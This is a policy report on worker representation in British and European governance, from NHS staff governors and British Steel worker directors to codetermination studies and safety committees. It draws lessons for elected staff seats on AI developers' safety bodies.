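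The Health Bill was still in the House of Lords on 26 November 2026, with peers tabling amendments for its committee stage (UK Parliament, *Health Bill*, 2026), so the councils keep their powers for now. The government planned for the Bill to become law by 1 April 2027, according to NHS Providers. After that, a trust could keep a similar group as an advisory body but could not give it the council's present powers. Unions are among the critics, and Guy Collis, a policy officer at UNISON, argued that the Bill would undermine the prime minister's own push for public control (Collis, *Health Bill threatens to derail Burnham's drive for public control*, 2026).

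Karin Smyth, the minister responsible, told MPs that trusts would still have to engage with staff, patients and local people, and that regulators would check how well they did it. Staff would lose their small share in choosing the board, which would consult them instead.

### British Steel's worker directors

Nationalised industry had already tried putting employees on boards, without an intermediate council. The government nationalised most of the steel industry in 1967, and the first twelve worker directors at the new British Steel Corporation took their seats in 1968.

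The corporation put three worker directors on the board of each of its four regional groups, but none on its main board. Unions put forward names through the TUC and the corporation's chairman made the final choice, without a general ballot of steelworkers. The worker directors kept their ordinary jobs and did the board work part-time, but they had to give up any union office.

Researchers from the University of Bradford studied the scheme closely. *Employee Participation in the British Steel Corporation, 1970*, archived as White, Brannen and colleagues (1981), was a survey based on face-to-face interviews with staff at nine plants, each with at least 2,000 employees. The researchers aimed to interview 5% of manual workers and 10% of foremen, clerical staff and technicians. They also studied the directors, and Brannen, Batstone and colleagues published the results as a book in 1976.

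According to the book, the worker directors had almost no effect on decisions, largely because the group boards did not make many. Executives settled the important questions beforehand or sent them up to the main board. The group boards mostly advised, so a worker director could persuade everyone in the room without changing anything.

The selection rules made this worse. Directors who had resigned as union officials no longer met regularly with shop stewards, the union representatives on the shop floor, so they had no easy way to hear complaints or report back. Managers were friendly and generous with their time, offering training and explaining the business, and the worker directors gradually came to see problems as managers did. This could look like changing sides to workers who expected their directors to fight for them.

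Job losses put the most strain on the role. The corporation was planning to close old works and cut its workforce heavily, and the study devoted a chapter to redundancy. Worker directors could speak about how to treat the people affected, but they did not stop the closures. This does not prove they failed, since some closures were probably unavoidable and a director's duty was to the corporation. But if staff representatives never change a contested decision, employees have little reason to value the seats.

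*Worker directors speak* (Bank and Jones, 1977) described the conflict from inside the role, including what unions and managers thought of it. From the early 1970s the corporation let worker directors keep their union posts and gave unions and employees more say in choosing them. The Bradford survey predates these changes, so its evidence is strongest about the original design, the worst version of the scheme. The scheme at British Steel lasted longer than most British experiments with worker directors, but it did not survive the company's privatisation in 1988.

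### The Post Office board

The Post Office experiment corrected two of British Steel's mistakes. Its union representatives sat on the main board and kept their ties to the unions.

According to a 1979 ministerial statement in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, Post Office managers and the Council of Post Office Unions agreed to try industrial democracy at every level of the business. In January 1978 the Labour industry secretary, Eric Varley, appointed seven union representatives as part-time members of the main board. The board had the same number of full-time managers, and a smaller group of independent members who belonged to neither side. The unions chose whom to nominate, so ordinary employees had a say only through their union.

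*Unions on the Board*, by Eric Batstone, Anthony Ferner and Michael Terry, was the academic study of the experiment. Batstone had also worked on the British Steel research. The study found that the union representatives asked more questions than their counterparts in steel and made managers explain themselves more carefully, but rarely changed the outcome. They knew a lot about industrial relations and how policies would work in practice, but less about finance and long-term planning. They also tended to leave pay and conditions to the normal bargaining between unions and managers, which kept the subjects on which they had most authority out of the boardroom.

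Many managers disliked the experiment and saw the representatives as the other side in a negotiation, so they preferred to settle differences among themselves before a meeting. The British Steel directors had lost touch with their union and grown closer to management, while the Post Office representatives stayed close to their unions and managers became guarded around them. The obvious remedy for either problem tends to make the other worse.

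The trial was due to last two years, until 31 December 1979. Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives won the general election that May. In November a Labour MP, Les Huckfield, told the Commons there was "a great deal of suspicion" that ministers were about to end the trial (Hansard). He said many trade unionists thought it had been valuable. On 4 December the employment secretary, James Prior, said he was not entirely satisfied that it had been a good experiment (Hansard). Eight days later, in its statement on the board's future, the government said it favoured employee involvement, but only in forms that employers and employees had agreed between themselves. Managers did not want to continue the trial, and the union representatives' appointments lapsed at the end of the year.

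Politics clearly played a part in ending the experiment. The article *Unions on the Board* (Batstone, Ferner and Terry, 1983) described continuing hostility from the Conservative Party and many employers towards laws on workers' participation. But the requirement for agreement would have been enough to end the experiment by itself, because it let managers veto further oversight of themselves.

The public could not easily judge the decision at the time, because the evaluation that managers and unions had requested from Warwick University's industrial relations unit was confidential to them (Hansard). The two-year trial was also very short. New directors usually need months to learn how a board works, and in an organisation as large as the Post Office, which then also ran the telephone network, many investments took longer than two years to show results. The experiment is good evidence of how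 managers and union representatives behave when a board suddenly changes, but weak evidence of how an established system would perform.

### Did staff governors catch safety failures?

The two industrial experiments were not designed to prevent accidents, so NHS trusts are a better test of whether staff representation improves safety. NHS staff often see unsafe care before anyone else does, and official inquiries have investigated the worst failures in detail.

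The most famous case is Mid Staffordshire, where patients suffered appalling neglect between 2005 and 2009. Some staff spoke up, including Helene Donnelly, an emergency department nurse who filed around a hundred reports about poor care. But the trust had a council with staff governors for only about the last year of that period, because it gained foundation status in February 2008. Robert Francis, whose public inquiry reported in 2013, did not treat the council as a safeguard that had worked. He recommended training governors better so that they would be more independent and more able to "expose and challenge deficiencies" in care.

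East Kent Hospitals is a stronger test because it had elected staff governors for almost all of the period that Bill Kirkup investigated. It became a foundation trust in March 2009, and his investigation covered its maternity services from 2009 to 2020. Kirkup reported in 2022 that better care could have led to a different outcome in 97 of the 202 cases his panel reviewed, including 45 of 65 baby deaths. He found that the board had repeatedly missed signs of serious trouble. The council of governors did not end the problems, whatever its staff members knew or did.

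Kirkup also found bullying and factions among maternity staff, with midwives and doctors failing to work as a team. This complicates the idea that staff representatives will protect the public from managers. In a divided workplace, the dominant group may win the election, and its own conduct may be the danger to the public. Colleagues can also be reluctant to accuse one another, especially if they have to keep working together.

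The evidence does not show that governors make hospitals less safe. Shrewsbury and Telford, an ordinary NHS trust with no governors, had a maternity scandal at least as bad. Donna Ockenden's review found in 2022 that about 200 babies might have survived with better care. Comparing the two kinds of trust across the country would not answer the question either, because the better-run hospitals were the ones that won foundation status. Evidence from inquiries is also biased because they investigate disasters. If a staff governor raised a concern early and the trust fixed it, no inquiry would record the success.

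NHS Providers' *Beyond Councils of Governors* (March 2026) reports on a discussion among trust chairs, non-executive directors, company secretaries and others. Participants said staff governors could convey the mood of an organisation "from the inside" and had given early warnings about pressure on services during the COVID-19 pandemic. This is encouraging, particularly because it came partly from chairs, whom governors can remove. But the report does not name a trust where a warning led to a particular decision, and it relies on what people remembered at a single event.

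The same group described weaknesses that would help explain East Kent. Governors did not get extensive training. Some had visited wards and reported what they found, but their feedback went into what participants called a "black hole". A council's influence depended heavily on whether the board was willing to listen, so it was probably weakest in the trusts that most needed it.

The council's main powers are also poorly suited to urgent problems. Governors can refuse to reappoint a chair or, with a three-quarters majority, remove one. But if a maternity unit is unsafe, they have no power to investigate or close it. They can summon directors and question them, but the board decides what to do.

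Since Mid Staffordshire, the NHS has relied more on Freedom to Speak Up Guardians, people inside each trust to whom staff can take concerns in confidence. Trusts appoint them, so they lack the independence that an election gives, but a frightened nurse may find it easier to talk to one privately than to raise a problem through a council that normally meets in public. NHS Providers found that trust leaders valued staff governors as a way to check what they were hearing from guardians. A board that hears about the same problem from both can less easily dismiss it as one person's grievance.

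## What has the Corporate Governance Code done for workers on company boards?

Parliament has put staff on the governing bodies of schools and the councils of hospital trusts, but it has never given employees of private companies a general right to elect directors. Companies can appoint worker directors voluntarily, but Pinsent Masons notes that UK law does not require it and few have done so. The nearest thing to a rule is Provision 5 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, which lists a worker director as one of several ways for a listed company to hear from its staff and is much less ambitious than two earlier plans.

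### From Bullock to Provision 5

In 1975 Harold Wilson's Labour government asked a committee under the historian Alan Bullock how, rather than whether, to put workers on boards. The Bullock Report (1977) dealt with companies with at least 2,000 employees. A majority of the committee proposed boards of $2x + y$ members. Shareholders and employees would each have $x$ directors, and the two sides would agree on a smaller, odd number $y$ of independent directors. For example, with $x = 4$ and $y = 3$, the board would have 11 members, and either side would need two of the three independents to win a contested vote.

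Employees could get these seats only through a union. A recognised union could call for a ballot of the whole workforce, in which a majority of voters, making up at least a third of all employees, had to be in favour. The unions would then pick the representatives, so non-union employees could vote on whether to have the seats but not on who filled them.

Employers fought the plan, and the three industrialists on the committee wrote a dissenting report. Unions disagreed among themselves, because some thought they could not share responsibility for a company's decisions and still bargain over them. In 1978 the government scaled the plan back to a third of the seats for workers, but it lost office the next year before it could legislate. The Post Office trial, with equal numbers of managers and union representatives, was probably the closest Britain came to trying Bullock's formula.

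In July 2016, while campaigning to lead the Conservative Party, Theresa May revived the idea by promising to have employees and consumers represented on company boards (Rees and Briône, 2021, *Workforce Engagement Report*). By November, as prime minister, she was telling business leaders that she would not force companies to appoint workers. The Conservatives' 2017 manifesto offered a choice of methods instead. The FRC wrote that choice into its 2018 Code and kept it in the 2024 Code, which took effect on 1 January 2025.

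Under Provision 5, a company should use one or more of these methods:

- a director appointed from the workforce (a worker director)
- a formal workforce advisory panel, which discusses the company's affairs with directors or senior managers but has no vote on the board
- a designated non-executive director, usually an outside director already on the board, who takes on the task of bringing workforce views to it

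A board that uses none of the methods listed in Provision 5 should explain what it does instead and why it considers that effective. The whole Code works on a comply-or-explain basis, so a company can depart from a provision if it gives its reasons publicly. But Provision 5 itself allows alternatives, so a company that relies mainly on a staff survey can say it has followed the provision, as long as it offers an explanation.

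A worker director doesn't have to be elected. The director must be "appointed from the workforce", but managers can make the choice. Pension law is stricter, since at least some scheme members must take part in selecting a member-nominated trustee. Provision 5 also treats all three methods as equal, although only one gives an employee a vote on the board. Consulting staff takes less control away from a board than sharing seats with them, so a company that wants to comply while giving up as little control as possible would choose consultation.

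### One company in 280

In a study published by the FRC, Chris Rees, a professor of employment relations, and Patrick Briône, of a charity that promotes workplace partnership, examined how companies responded. They read the annual reports of 280 companies in the FTSE 350 (the largest companies on the London stock market), leaving out 70 that had few or no employees. They also received 70 replies to a survey and interviewed people at 17 companies.

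Of the 280 companies, 191 had newly adopted at least one of the three methods, but only one had appointed worker directors. Another four already had them, making five in all. Just one company had them before May's speech, according to Board Agenda's *Workforce voice in corporate governance* (2021).

Katarzyna Chalaczkiewicz-Ladna, Irene-Marie Esser and Iain MacNeil of Glasgow University examined the 2020 annual reports of 98 FTSE 100 companies. None of the companies had an employee director, Board Agenda reported in 2023. The latest comparable figures are in the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025), which covers 100 randomly chosen companies of various sizes.

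| Method | 280 FTSE 350 companies, 2019–20 | 98 FTSE 100 companies, 2020 | 100 companies, 2025 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designated non-executive director only | 40% | 27% | 49% |
| Advisory panel only | 12% | 20% | 7% |
| Both | 16% | 16% | 12% |
| New worker director | Under 1% | None | No separate figure |
| Existing or alternative arrangements | 32% | 37% | 15% |
| Unclear or not stated | – | – | 16% |

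The samples differ too much to show a trend, but in all three, companies clearly preferred methods that don't change the board's membership.

Companies gave Rees and Briône several reasons for rejecting worker directors. Some thought an employee would lack the experience, or would face a conflict between a director's duties and loyalty to colleagues. Others feared that worker directors would be too loyal to the chief executive who appointed them, or that colleagues would gradually stop trusting someone who sat with the bosses. British Steel's experience gives some support to the worry about losing colleagues' trust.

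The most common objection was that one person couldn't speak for a large, complicated business with staff in many countries. Rees and Briône pointed out that the same companies do not consider themselves too large for a single board or chief executive. That reply is fair if the worker director's job is to exercise judgment, like every other director's, but weaker if the job is to report what the whole workforce thinks, which would be hard for anyone to do alone.

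The human resources director at a company with an elected worker director suspected that other companies simply feared losing control or being asked an awkward question. She conceded that having one takes a lot of work, because an elected employee needs proper training and support.

### Outside directors and hand-picked panels

Frances O'Grady, then general secretary of the TUC, scorned the idea of giving the task to an existing outside director. She told MPs that you could not "put a flat cap on somebody and hand them a whippet" and call the result a worker's perspective (Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2016).

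Rees and Briône's findings largely support her view. In their survey, only about one in five designated non-executive directors had worked in human resources, and none had been a trade unionist or a workforce representative. Most visited sites and read staff surveys, but only 16% met union representatives. One company had only sent staff a circular inviting them to get in touch. In some annual reports, the pages on workforce engagement did not mention the designated director, and Rees and Briône compared such directors to a "vestigial limb".

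Even when designated directors gathered staff opinions, someone else usually presented them. The designated director led on workforce issues at only 28% of the companies that had one, while the chief executive led at 40%. A board should not have to rely on the chief executive to find out whether staff agree with the chief executive. In the FRC's 2025 sample, about a quarter of companies with a designated director still did not say whether that person had engaged with employees during the year.

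Panels did better than designated directors. They met regularly, and their members could discuss a question together before giving the board an opinion, which isn't possible in occasional conversations on site visits. Among companies with panels, 42% thought the Code had significantly improved their engagement with staff, compared with 10% of those with a designated director. One outside director who worked with a panel could not see how others managed without one.

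Managers, however, often decided who sat on the panel. Most surveyed companies with panels combined selection by managers with some kind of staff vote or nomination. At one company, nearly 10,000 employees put themselves forward for 12 places. About 1,000 of them had worked there long enough and had the backing of at least ten colleagues. The human resources director cut the list to four candidates for each place, and the chief executive, the chair and the designated director made the final choice from short videos.

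This process gave the panel a balance of regions, grades, sexes and ethnic groups, which an election might not have done. It also let the chief executive help choose the people who would comment on the chief executive's decisions. A panel meant to warn the board that managers were taking dangerous risks would need to be more independent.

Staff notice who chooses the panel's members. At another company, both unions wrote to say that the new panel was unnecessary, and few people came to its meetings. The human resources director doubted that its members could compete with elected union officials. At a company with a long-established panel, each department elected its own representatives, and a manager said that simply selecting people "would be frowned upon". An employee representative helped present that panel's views to the board.

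None of this changed many decisions. Only 6% of companies surveyed said their chosen method had significantly improved boardroom decision-making, while 71% reported minor improvements and 23% no effect. A quarter could not name an occasion in the previous year when hearing from staff had changed the company's approach. These companies had volunteered to answer questions about staff engagement and were assessing themselves, so the true results were probably worse. However, most of the arrangements were only a year or two old, and the pandemic had disrupted them.

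The clearest example of influence came from a company whose unions had a forum with its directors. Staff complained about rest time, the complaint reached the board through the forum, and the company set up a working group. The forum had existed for years before the Code, whose only effect on it was better attendance by board members.

Three years later, in *Employee voice at board level* (2024), Rees and Briône judged the framework "weak and ineffective", despite some pockets of good practice. They argued that fundamental reform would need a different idea of what companies are for, one that recognises workers as investors in the business alongside shareholders. Their evidence also suggests that most boards, when given a choice of methods, chose one that left their own power intact. Two-thirds of those surveyed made the choice with little or no involvement from workforce representatives.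 AI developers given a similar choice would probably also choose methods that left their boards' power intact.

### Elected at FirstGroup, recruited at Capita

Rees and Briône interviewed people at two companies with worker directors. They did not name the companies, but the details closely match FirstGroup, the bus and rail company, and Capita, an outsourcing company.

FirstGroup's scheme began with a buyout of Aberdeen's municipal bus company that gave the workers a financial stake. As the group bought other bus and train companies, it gave them employee directors too. Staff at each operating company elected their own employee director in an independently supervised ballot. These directors then nominated one person for the main board, subject to approval by its nomination committee and a shareholder vote. Frontline staff therefore had only an indirect say in who joined the main board, and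 the existing board could reject a nominee it thought unsuitable.

Mick Barker, who held the main-board seat in 2016, told MPs that about 30 people had been interested when he first stood for election at one of the group's train companies. Asked what had set him apart, he said drivers tended to be the largest group of staff in the rail industry, and he was a driver. His answer points to a weakness of workplace elections. An AI developer's largest department would have the same advantage, and it might not be the one that knows most about safety.

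Capita ran a recruitment exercise instead. In 2019 it considered 400 candidates from a workforce of about 70,000 and appointed a chartered accountant and a chartered civil engineer. The two had completed an online questionnaire, an independent assessment and interviews with senior figures, including the chief executive and the chair. The company paid them the usual fee for a non-executive director on top of their salaries and gave each two mentors. This process is a good way to find people who understand company accounts, but it is less good for finding people who will oppose the chief executive, because the chief executive was one of the interviewers.

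The two routes led to different jobs. At the company that resembles FirstGroup, the main-board employee director worked with 14 local ones, combined their reports into one for the board, and spent one day in every 14 back on the front line. He could tell the board whether things the executives described were happening. At the company that resembles Capita, one of the worker directors told the researchers that she spoke only as one employee, not for the employees as a group. She still helped the board interpret staff surveys and decide what to ask in them. But if she disagreed with the executives, they could treat her view as one person's opinion.

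An elected representative doesn't necessarily speak for everyone either. The elected system covered only the company's UK staff, so its North American employees had no vote. The elected representative at Sports Direct, the retailer, had no network of local directors to draw on. She was a store manager who attended board meetings as an observer before becoming a full director in January 2019, initially for one year. Mears, a housing repairs company, gave an employee a board seat in 2018.

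Rees and Briône found no trouble over confidentiality at either of the two companies they studied, though companies often say they could not trust a worker director with confidential papers. The elected director had "totally full access" to confidential material, and Barker had earlier told MPs that in almost five years he had never felt left out of a decision. Post Office managers had been far more guarded.

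Secrecy also left colleagues with little information to guide their votes at the next election, because when they asked the elected director what was happening on the board, he had to reply that he couldn't tell them.

Two companies are a small sample, and the people who vouched for the arrangements also ran them. An AI developer's secrets may also be more dangerous than a bus company's if, for instance, a board paper describes how to get past a model's safeguards. Still, directors of any listed company see information that could move its share price, and these employees apparently handled it as well as their colleagues did. An AI developer has no good reason, on this evidence, to assume that elected staff would leak. If necessary, a safety committee could restrict all its members' access to the most hazardous technical details.

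### What happened to FirstGroup's seat

FirstGroup had an employee director on its board for decades. On 12 June 2025 it announced that its employee director, Ant Green, would not stand for re-election in July and that a designated non-executive director would replace the role (FirstGroup, *Director change*, 2025). The company said it was restructuring as the bus and rail industries entered a period of significant change, and had reviewed how it heard from staff. Myrtle Dawes, a chemical engineer who already sat on the board, took on the designated role.

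FirstGroup's *Annual Report and Accounts 2026* (2026) confirms the change and says Dawes now chairs a Colleague Advisory Panel. The board receives reports of its meetings. A panel may hear from more parts of the business than one director could, and an outside director with a panel is much stronger than an outside director alone. But no employee now votes on the board's decisions. FirstGroup also reported that it had complied with the Code throughout the year in which it removed the seat, as Provision 5 entitled it to do.

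The loss of the seat bears on one of the main lessons Rees and Briône drew from their research, that a company's culture appears to matter more than the method it chooses. The FRC took up the point in its press release, *Workforce engagement lies at the heart of good corporate governance* (2021), which put a genuine desire to listen ahead of the exact method. That is probably true at any given moment, since a board that doesn't want to listen can ignore a worker director as easily as a panel. But the method matters more over a longer period, because a company's leaders change. Rees and Briône noted that worker directors at least guaranteed staff a direct voice, while the other methods depended on the goodwill of whoever carried messages to the board.

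At FirstGroup, even that guarantee depended on goodwill. The company in the study that resembles FirstGroup had written the principle of employee directors into its articles of association, a company's basic rulebook. If that company was FirstGroup, the seat was lost despite the articles. An AI developer that wanted its staff seats to outlast its current leaders would have to make them much harder to remove.

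It is less clear whether or when Capita's worker seats ended. It made Nneka Abulokwe its designated non-executive director for colleague engagement in early 2024, according to Capita's *Directorate Changes and withdrawal of AGM Resolution* (2026), but a company can have a designated director and worker directors at the same time.

### How many are left?

There is no reliable current count of worker directors at listed companies. The FRC's 2025 figures have no separate category for them, and the published categories add up to only 99 of 100 companies, so the figures do not rule out worker directors in the sample. Of the five FTSE 350 companies that had worker directors in 2020, FirstGroup has given them up. Another had a German-style supervisory board, a description that fits TUI, a travel company that moved its listing from London to Frankfurt in 2024. However, the pub chain JD Wetherspoon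 put employees on its board in 2021.

Fewer than a dozen companies in the FTSE indices have ever had worker directors, according to Young in *Firstgroup quietly ends long-running employee director policy*. Probably only a handful have them today, and even fewer have worker directors elected by staff.

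## Do elected representatives change decisions or reduce accidents?

Britain has too few worker directors for anyone to measure their effects, and boards that choose to admit employees probably differ from other boards in many ways. Some European countries have required worker directors at certain firms but not at very similar ones, which allows a much fairer comparison. Britain does have nearly fifty years' experience of safety representatives, workers whom employers must consult about health and safety. The European studies mostly measure money and jobs, while British studies of safety representatives mostly measure injuries to staff.

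### A natural experiment in Germany

The cleanest comparison comes from German company law. From 1952, almost every stock corporation had to give workers at least a third of the seats on its supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the top executives and approves large investments. A 1994 reform ended this requirement for new corporations with up to 500 employees. Corporations that already existed on 10 August 1994 had to keep their worker directors permanently and could not avoid this by re-registering as new ones.

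Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, compared corporations formed in the two years before that date with those formed in the two years after. Founders had little chance to time their incorporation around it, because politicians agreed to treat old and new firms differently in a last-minute compromise in May 1994, and the cut-off was the day after the law's publication. The researchers found no rush of new corporations just after the cut-off.

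Firms formed earlier are also older, and age might affect pay or investment. To remove this effect, the researchers used limited liability companies, whose rules the reform left alone. Let $S$ be the average outcome at stock corporations and $L$ the average at limited liability companies, each formed before or after the cut-off. The effect of worker directors is then

$$(S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}) - (L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}).$$

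If older stock corporations pay 3% more than newer ones, and older limited liability companies pay 2% more than newer ones, only the difference of one percentage point counts as the effect of worker directors.

Worker directors had no detectable effect on wages. The estimates ranged from 0.4% to 2.3%, and the researchers ruled out effects much above 4%. Pay gaps inside firms did not change, and profits were not clearly higher or lower.

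The result for investment was more surprising. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling had predicted in 1979 that workers with a share of control over a firm would start "eating it up" by turning its assets into pay until investors stayed away. Jäger and colleagues found no sign of this. They estimated that fixed assets, such as buildings, equipment and patents, were at least 50% higher in firms with worker directors, but the margin of error included zero. The estimates for fixed assets per worker were about as large and somewhat more precise, and some versions were statistically significant. It is hard to believe that giving workers a third of board seats raises investment by half. The study is good evidence that worker directors do not drive investment away, but much weaker evidence that they attract it.

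Fewer than 7% of the corporations formed after the reform ever reached 500 employees, and most were not listed on a stock exchange, so the results may not carry over to a company that raises billions of pounds to train AI models. The data also left out dividends, so the study could have missed gains or losses to owners.

### Norway, Finland and France

Norwegian data show how easily worker directors can be credited with effects they didn't cause. *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues, 2020) followed workers and firms from 2004 to 2014. People who moved from a firm without worker directors to one with them gained about 4% in pay, compared with former colleagues who moved to another firm without them. Pay was also more stable at firms with worker directors. When a firm's value added (roughly, its revenue minus the cost of its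 inputs) fell by 10%, wages fell by 0.2% at firms with worker directors and by 0.9% at firms without them.

But firms with worker directors tend to be larger and more unionised, and once Blandhol and colleagues took account of this, the advantages disappeared. They also looked at the firm size at which Norwegian workers gain a right to board seats. The proportion of firms with worker directors jumps at that size, but wages do not. Pay also did not change noticeably in the years after a firm adopted worker directors. Comparisons of AI developers will face the same problem, because a developer that volunteers to give its staff seats may already be more careful than its rivals.

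The largest benefit appeared in Finland, where workers got the least power. A law that took effect in 1991 gave staff in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation, but left each firm and its workers to negotiate the form. If they could not agree, workers could claim 20% of the seats on either the board or a management body, whichever the firm chose. In the early years, representatives most often sat on the management team, where they could speak but almost never vote.

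*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compared firms above and below the 150-employee line, before and after the law. Labour productivity rose by about 7% more in the firms the law covered. During a deep recession, the share of their workers who lost their jobs and became unemployed or left the workforce was about two percentage points, or 14%, lower. Workers were about as likely as before to leave for another job.

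Since the representatives could rarely vote, the gains presumably came from better information, as Freeman and Lazear's model of works councils would predict. The productivity estimate is fairly imprecise, and a severe recession may be an unusually good time for managers and staff to share bad news. Still, the result suggests that a company can get much of this benefit without giving the representative a vote. It offers less support for the idea that a representative can stop executives from carrying out a decision they have already made.

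French employers have a more hostile relationship with unions than German and Nordic employers do, so France is a useful test of whether worker directors can function without goodwill. A 2015 law required private companies with at least 1,000 employees in France to have one or two employee directors, depending on the size of the board. Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke (2025), in *A Seat at the Table*, found that fewer people left the firms covered by the law and that these firms made less use of fixed-term contracts. Wages did not consistently change, and company performance did not suffer. Stricter redundancy rules also start at 1,000 employees and could have confused the results, but those rules dated from 2002, so the researchers looked at what changed after 2015.

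### Why are the effects so small?

Jäger and Schoefer call codetermination "a moderate institution" in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (2026), an overview of their own research. Their work with Shakked Noy also covered ten major reforms across 14 European democracies between 1960 and 2019, and found no significant effect on growth in wages, productivity or national income per person. Comparisons between whole countries are imprecise and could easily miss a small effect.

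The simplest explanation for worker directors' limited influence is that shareholders' directors can nearly always outvote them. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) gathers surveys and interviews in which managers and worker representatives agreed that the representatives mainly influenced working conditions. Representatives typically heard about strategic decisions after managers had made up their minds. Fewer than 5% of the Finnish representatives surveyed thought they could affect such decisions.

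A broader survey found slightly more influence. *The UK policy challenges implicit in board-level employee representation* (Waddington and Conchon, 2014) reported replies from 4,124 employee representatives on company boards, most of them in Germany, Austria and the Nordic countries. About 45% said the board only informed or consulted them, while a third said they took part in decisions or discussed matters until the board reached a shared position. Among those whose company had recently restructured, 32% felt they had influenced the process and 41% felt they had not.

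Waddington and Conchon also pointed out that a multinational's senior managers may decide the future of a foreign subsidiary without consulting its board. Staff could therefore win a seat on the board of an American AI developer's British subsidiary and still have no say in a release that executives at the parent company had approved.

Elected members can sometimes influence decisions even when they hold a minority of seats. Boards with worker directors often try to reach unanimous decisions, according to interviews cited in the review by Jäger and colleagues, and worker directors sometimes hold the deciding votes when shareholders' representatives disagree. On a safety committee of seven, one elected member could decide the outcome if the other six split evenly, but their vote could not stop a model's release if all six supported it.

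Another explanation is that many European firms already listen to their staff. In a 2013 survey, just under half of managers at firms without formal representation said employees had been directly involved in the firm's most important recent decision. At firms with formal representation, 60% of managers said representatives had been involved. Managers may count even minor consultation as involvement. But if their answers are roughly right, a board seat adds little to the involvement workers already had. It might add more at a company whose managers rarely consult staff.

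The French results count somewhat against this explanation, because labour relations in France are hostile and the effects were still modest. They are not conclusive, because French workers got only one or two seats and may have had too little power. Strong unions and labour laws may also leave worker directors less to do, but Jäger and colleagues considered this their most speculative explanation.

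Research on German companies where workers hold half the board seats doesn't settle whether more seats make a bigger difference. One comparison in the review found that these companies paid 3.3% less than companies where workers held a third of the seats, but protected their staff better from layoffs in a downturn. Another found that equal representation, introduced in 1951, raised wages by 5–6% in iron and steel but not in mining. More power probably has larger effects, but the direction of those effects differs between studies.

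This research is good evidence that giving staff a minority of elected board seats is unlikely to ruin an AI developer or deter its investors. It gives much weaker support to the idea that such seats would change what the company does, because training or releasing a powerful model is a strategic decision, and worker directors report having the least influence over strategy.

### What safety representatives can do

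Safety representatives are the closest equivalent in ordinary British workplaces to elected members of an AI safety committee. They focus on risk, and many have legal rights that worker directors on European boards may lack.

Under the *Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977*, a union that the employer recognises for bargaining can appoint safety representatives from among the employees. Some union branches elect these representatives, but the law does not require an election. The *Health and Safety (Consultation with Employees) Regulations 1996* cover workers who have no union safety representative. The employer must consult these workers, but can choose whether to do so directly or through representatives they elect.

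| | Union appointees (1977 rules) | Elected representatives (1996 rules) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Normally every three months, and after serious accidents | No right to inspect |
| Investigations | Can investigate hazards, accidents and colleagues' complaints | Can raise hazards with the employer, but have no right to investigate |
| Information | Can see safety documents the employer must keep by law, and other information they need for the role | Receive the information they need to take part in consultation |
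| Paid time | For their duties and training | For their duties and training |
| Safety committee | Employer must set one up within three months if two representatives ask in writing | No right to require one |

Representatives who must win a vote of their colleagues have weaker rights than those who need not. An election gives a representative a mandate but not access to the factory floor or accident records. Anyone designing an elected staff seat at an AI developer would therefore need to write down what its holder can inspect and which documents they can see.

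Both sets of rules require employers to consult "in good time" about changes that could substantially affect health and safety, including new technology. Employers can withhold information if disclosing it would damage national security, or would seriously harm the business for reasons unrelated to health and safety. An AI developer that copied these rules could probably use the business exception to keep many of its research secrets from a representative.

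Neither set of rules gives representatives a veto. A safety committee under the 1977 rules keeps safety measures under review, but managers make the decisions. If they ignore a serious hazard, a representative can go to an official inspector, who can stop dangerous work. In Sweden, safety representatives can themselves halt work that poses an immediate and serious danger until an inspector decides whether it may continue. Both systems rely on an outside official who can overrule the employer.

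### Do safety committees prevent injuries?

*Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (Reilly, Paci and Holl, 1995) is the best-known British study. It used a 1990 government-backed survey of workplaces to compare manufacturing plants with different safety arrangements. Plants with a joint committee of managers and employees, where unions appointed all the employee members, had 5.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 workers than plants where managers alone handled safety. The TUC has presented this as half the injury rate, and the figure became a standard argument for union safety committees.

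The finding is less reliable than its fame suggests. In 2004, researchers repeated the analysis step by step and then examined the next survey, from 1998. The specific results did not hold up in either, but the more general conclusion that employers should not leave health and safety to managers alone did.

Litwin's *Trade Unions and Industrial Injury in Great Britain* (2000) also used the 1998 survey and concluded that unions tend to organise in accident-prone workplaces and then reduce injuries there. The campaigning magazine Hazards reports this as a 24% lower injury rate where a union is present. The benefit did not grow steadily with the union's strength, since workplaces where employers would hire only union members were not necessarily safer than those where they merely recognised a union.

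Other studies found more injuries where more workers belonged to unions. One of them, a 2000 Cambridge University study cited in the TUC's own summary of the evidence (2015), also found that the odds of injury were lower where there were committees and safety representatives than where employers merely informed workers about risks. *Trade Unions, institutional mediation and industrial safety* (Nichols, Walters and Tasiran, 2007) notes that results in this field are often indeterminate, and that unions sometimes appear to be associated with danger instead of safety.

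Selection could explain much of this confusion. Workers in a dangerous plant have more reason than office workers to join a union and demand a committee. Suppose there are 100 dangerous workplaces with 20 injuries a year each and 100 safer ones with 5. Committees form in 80 of the dangerous workplaces and 20 of the safer ones, and every committee cuts injuries by a quarter. Workplaces with committees will then average 12.75 injuries a year, and those without will average 8. A researcher who compared only these averages would wrongly conclude that committees increase injuries by almost 60%.

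Studies try to correct for this by comparing workplaces of similar size in the same industry, but two chemical plants of the same size can still carry very different risks. The bias can also run the other way. A conscientious employer may welcome a committee and also buy better machinery, and the committee will then appear to have prevented accidents that the machinery prevented.

Better reporting can also hide a fall in injuries. Suppose workers report half of their injuries before a committee exists and 80% afterwards, because they trust the representative to protect them. If actual injuries fall from 100 to 75, recorded injuries rise from 50 to 60. An AI developer with an elected safety representative might likewise record more incidents in the first year, and it would be a mistake to treat that as a failure.

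The British evidence makes it likely that worker involvement prevents some injuries, but the claim that it halves them is unreliable. None of these studies had a method as good as the German cut-off date for separating the effect of committees from the reasons workplaces set them up.

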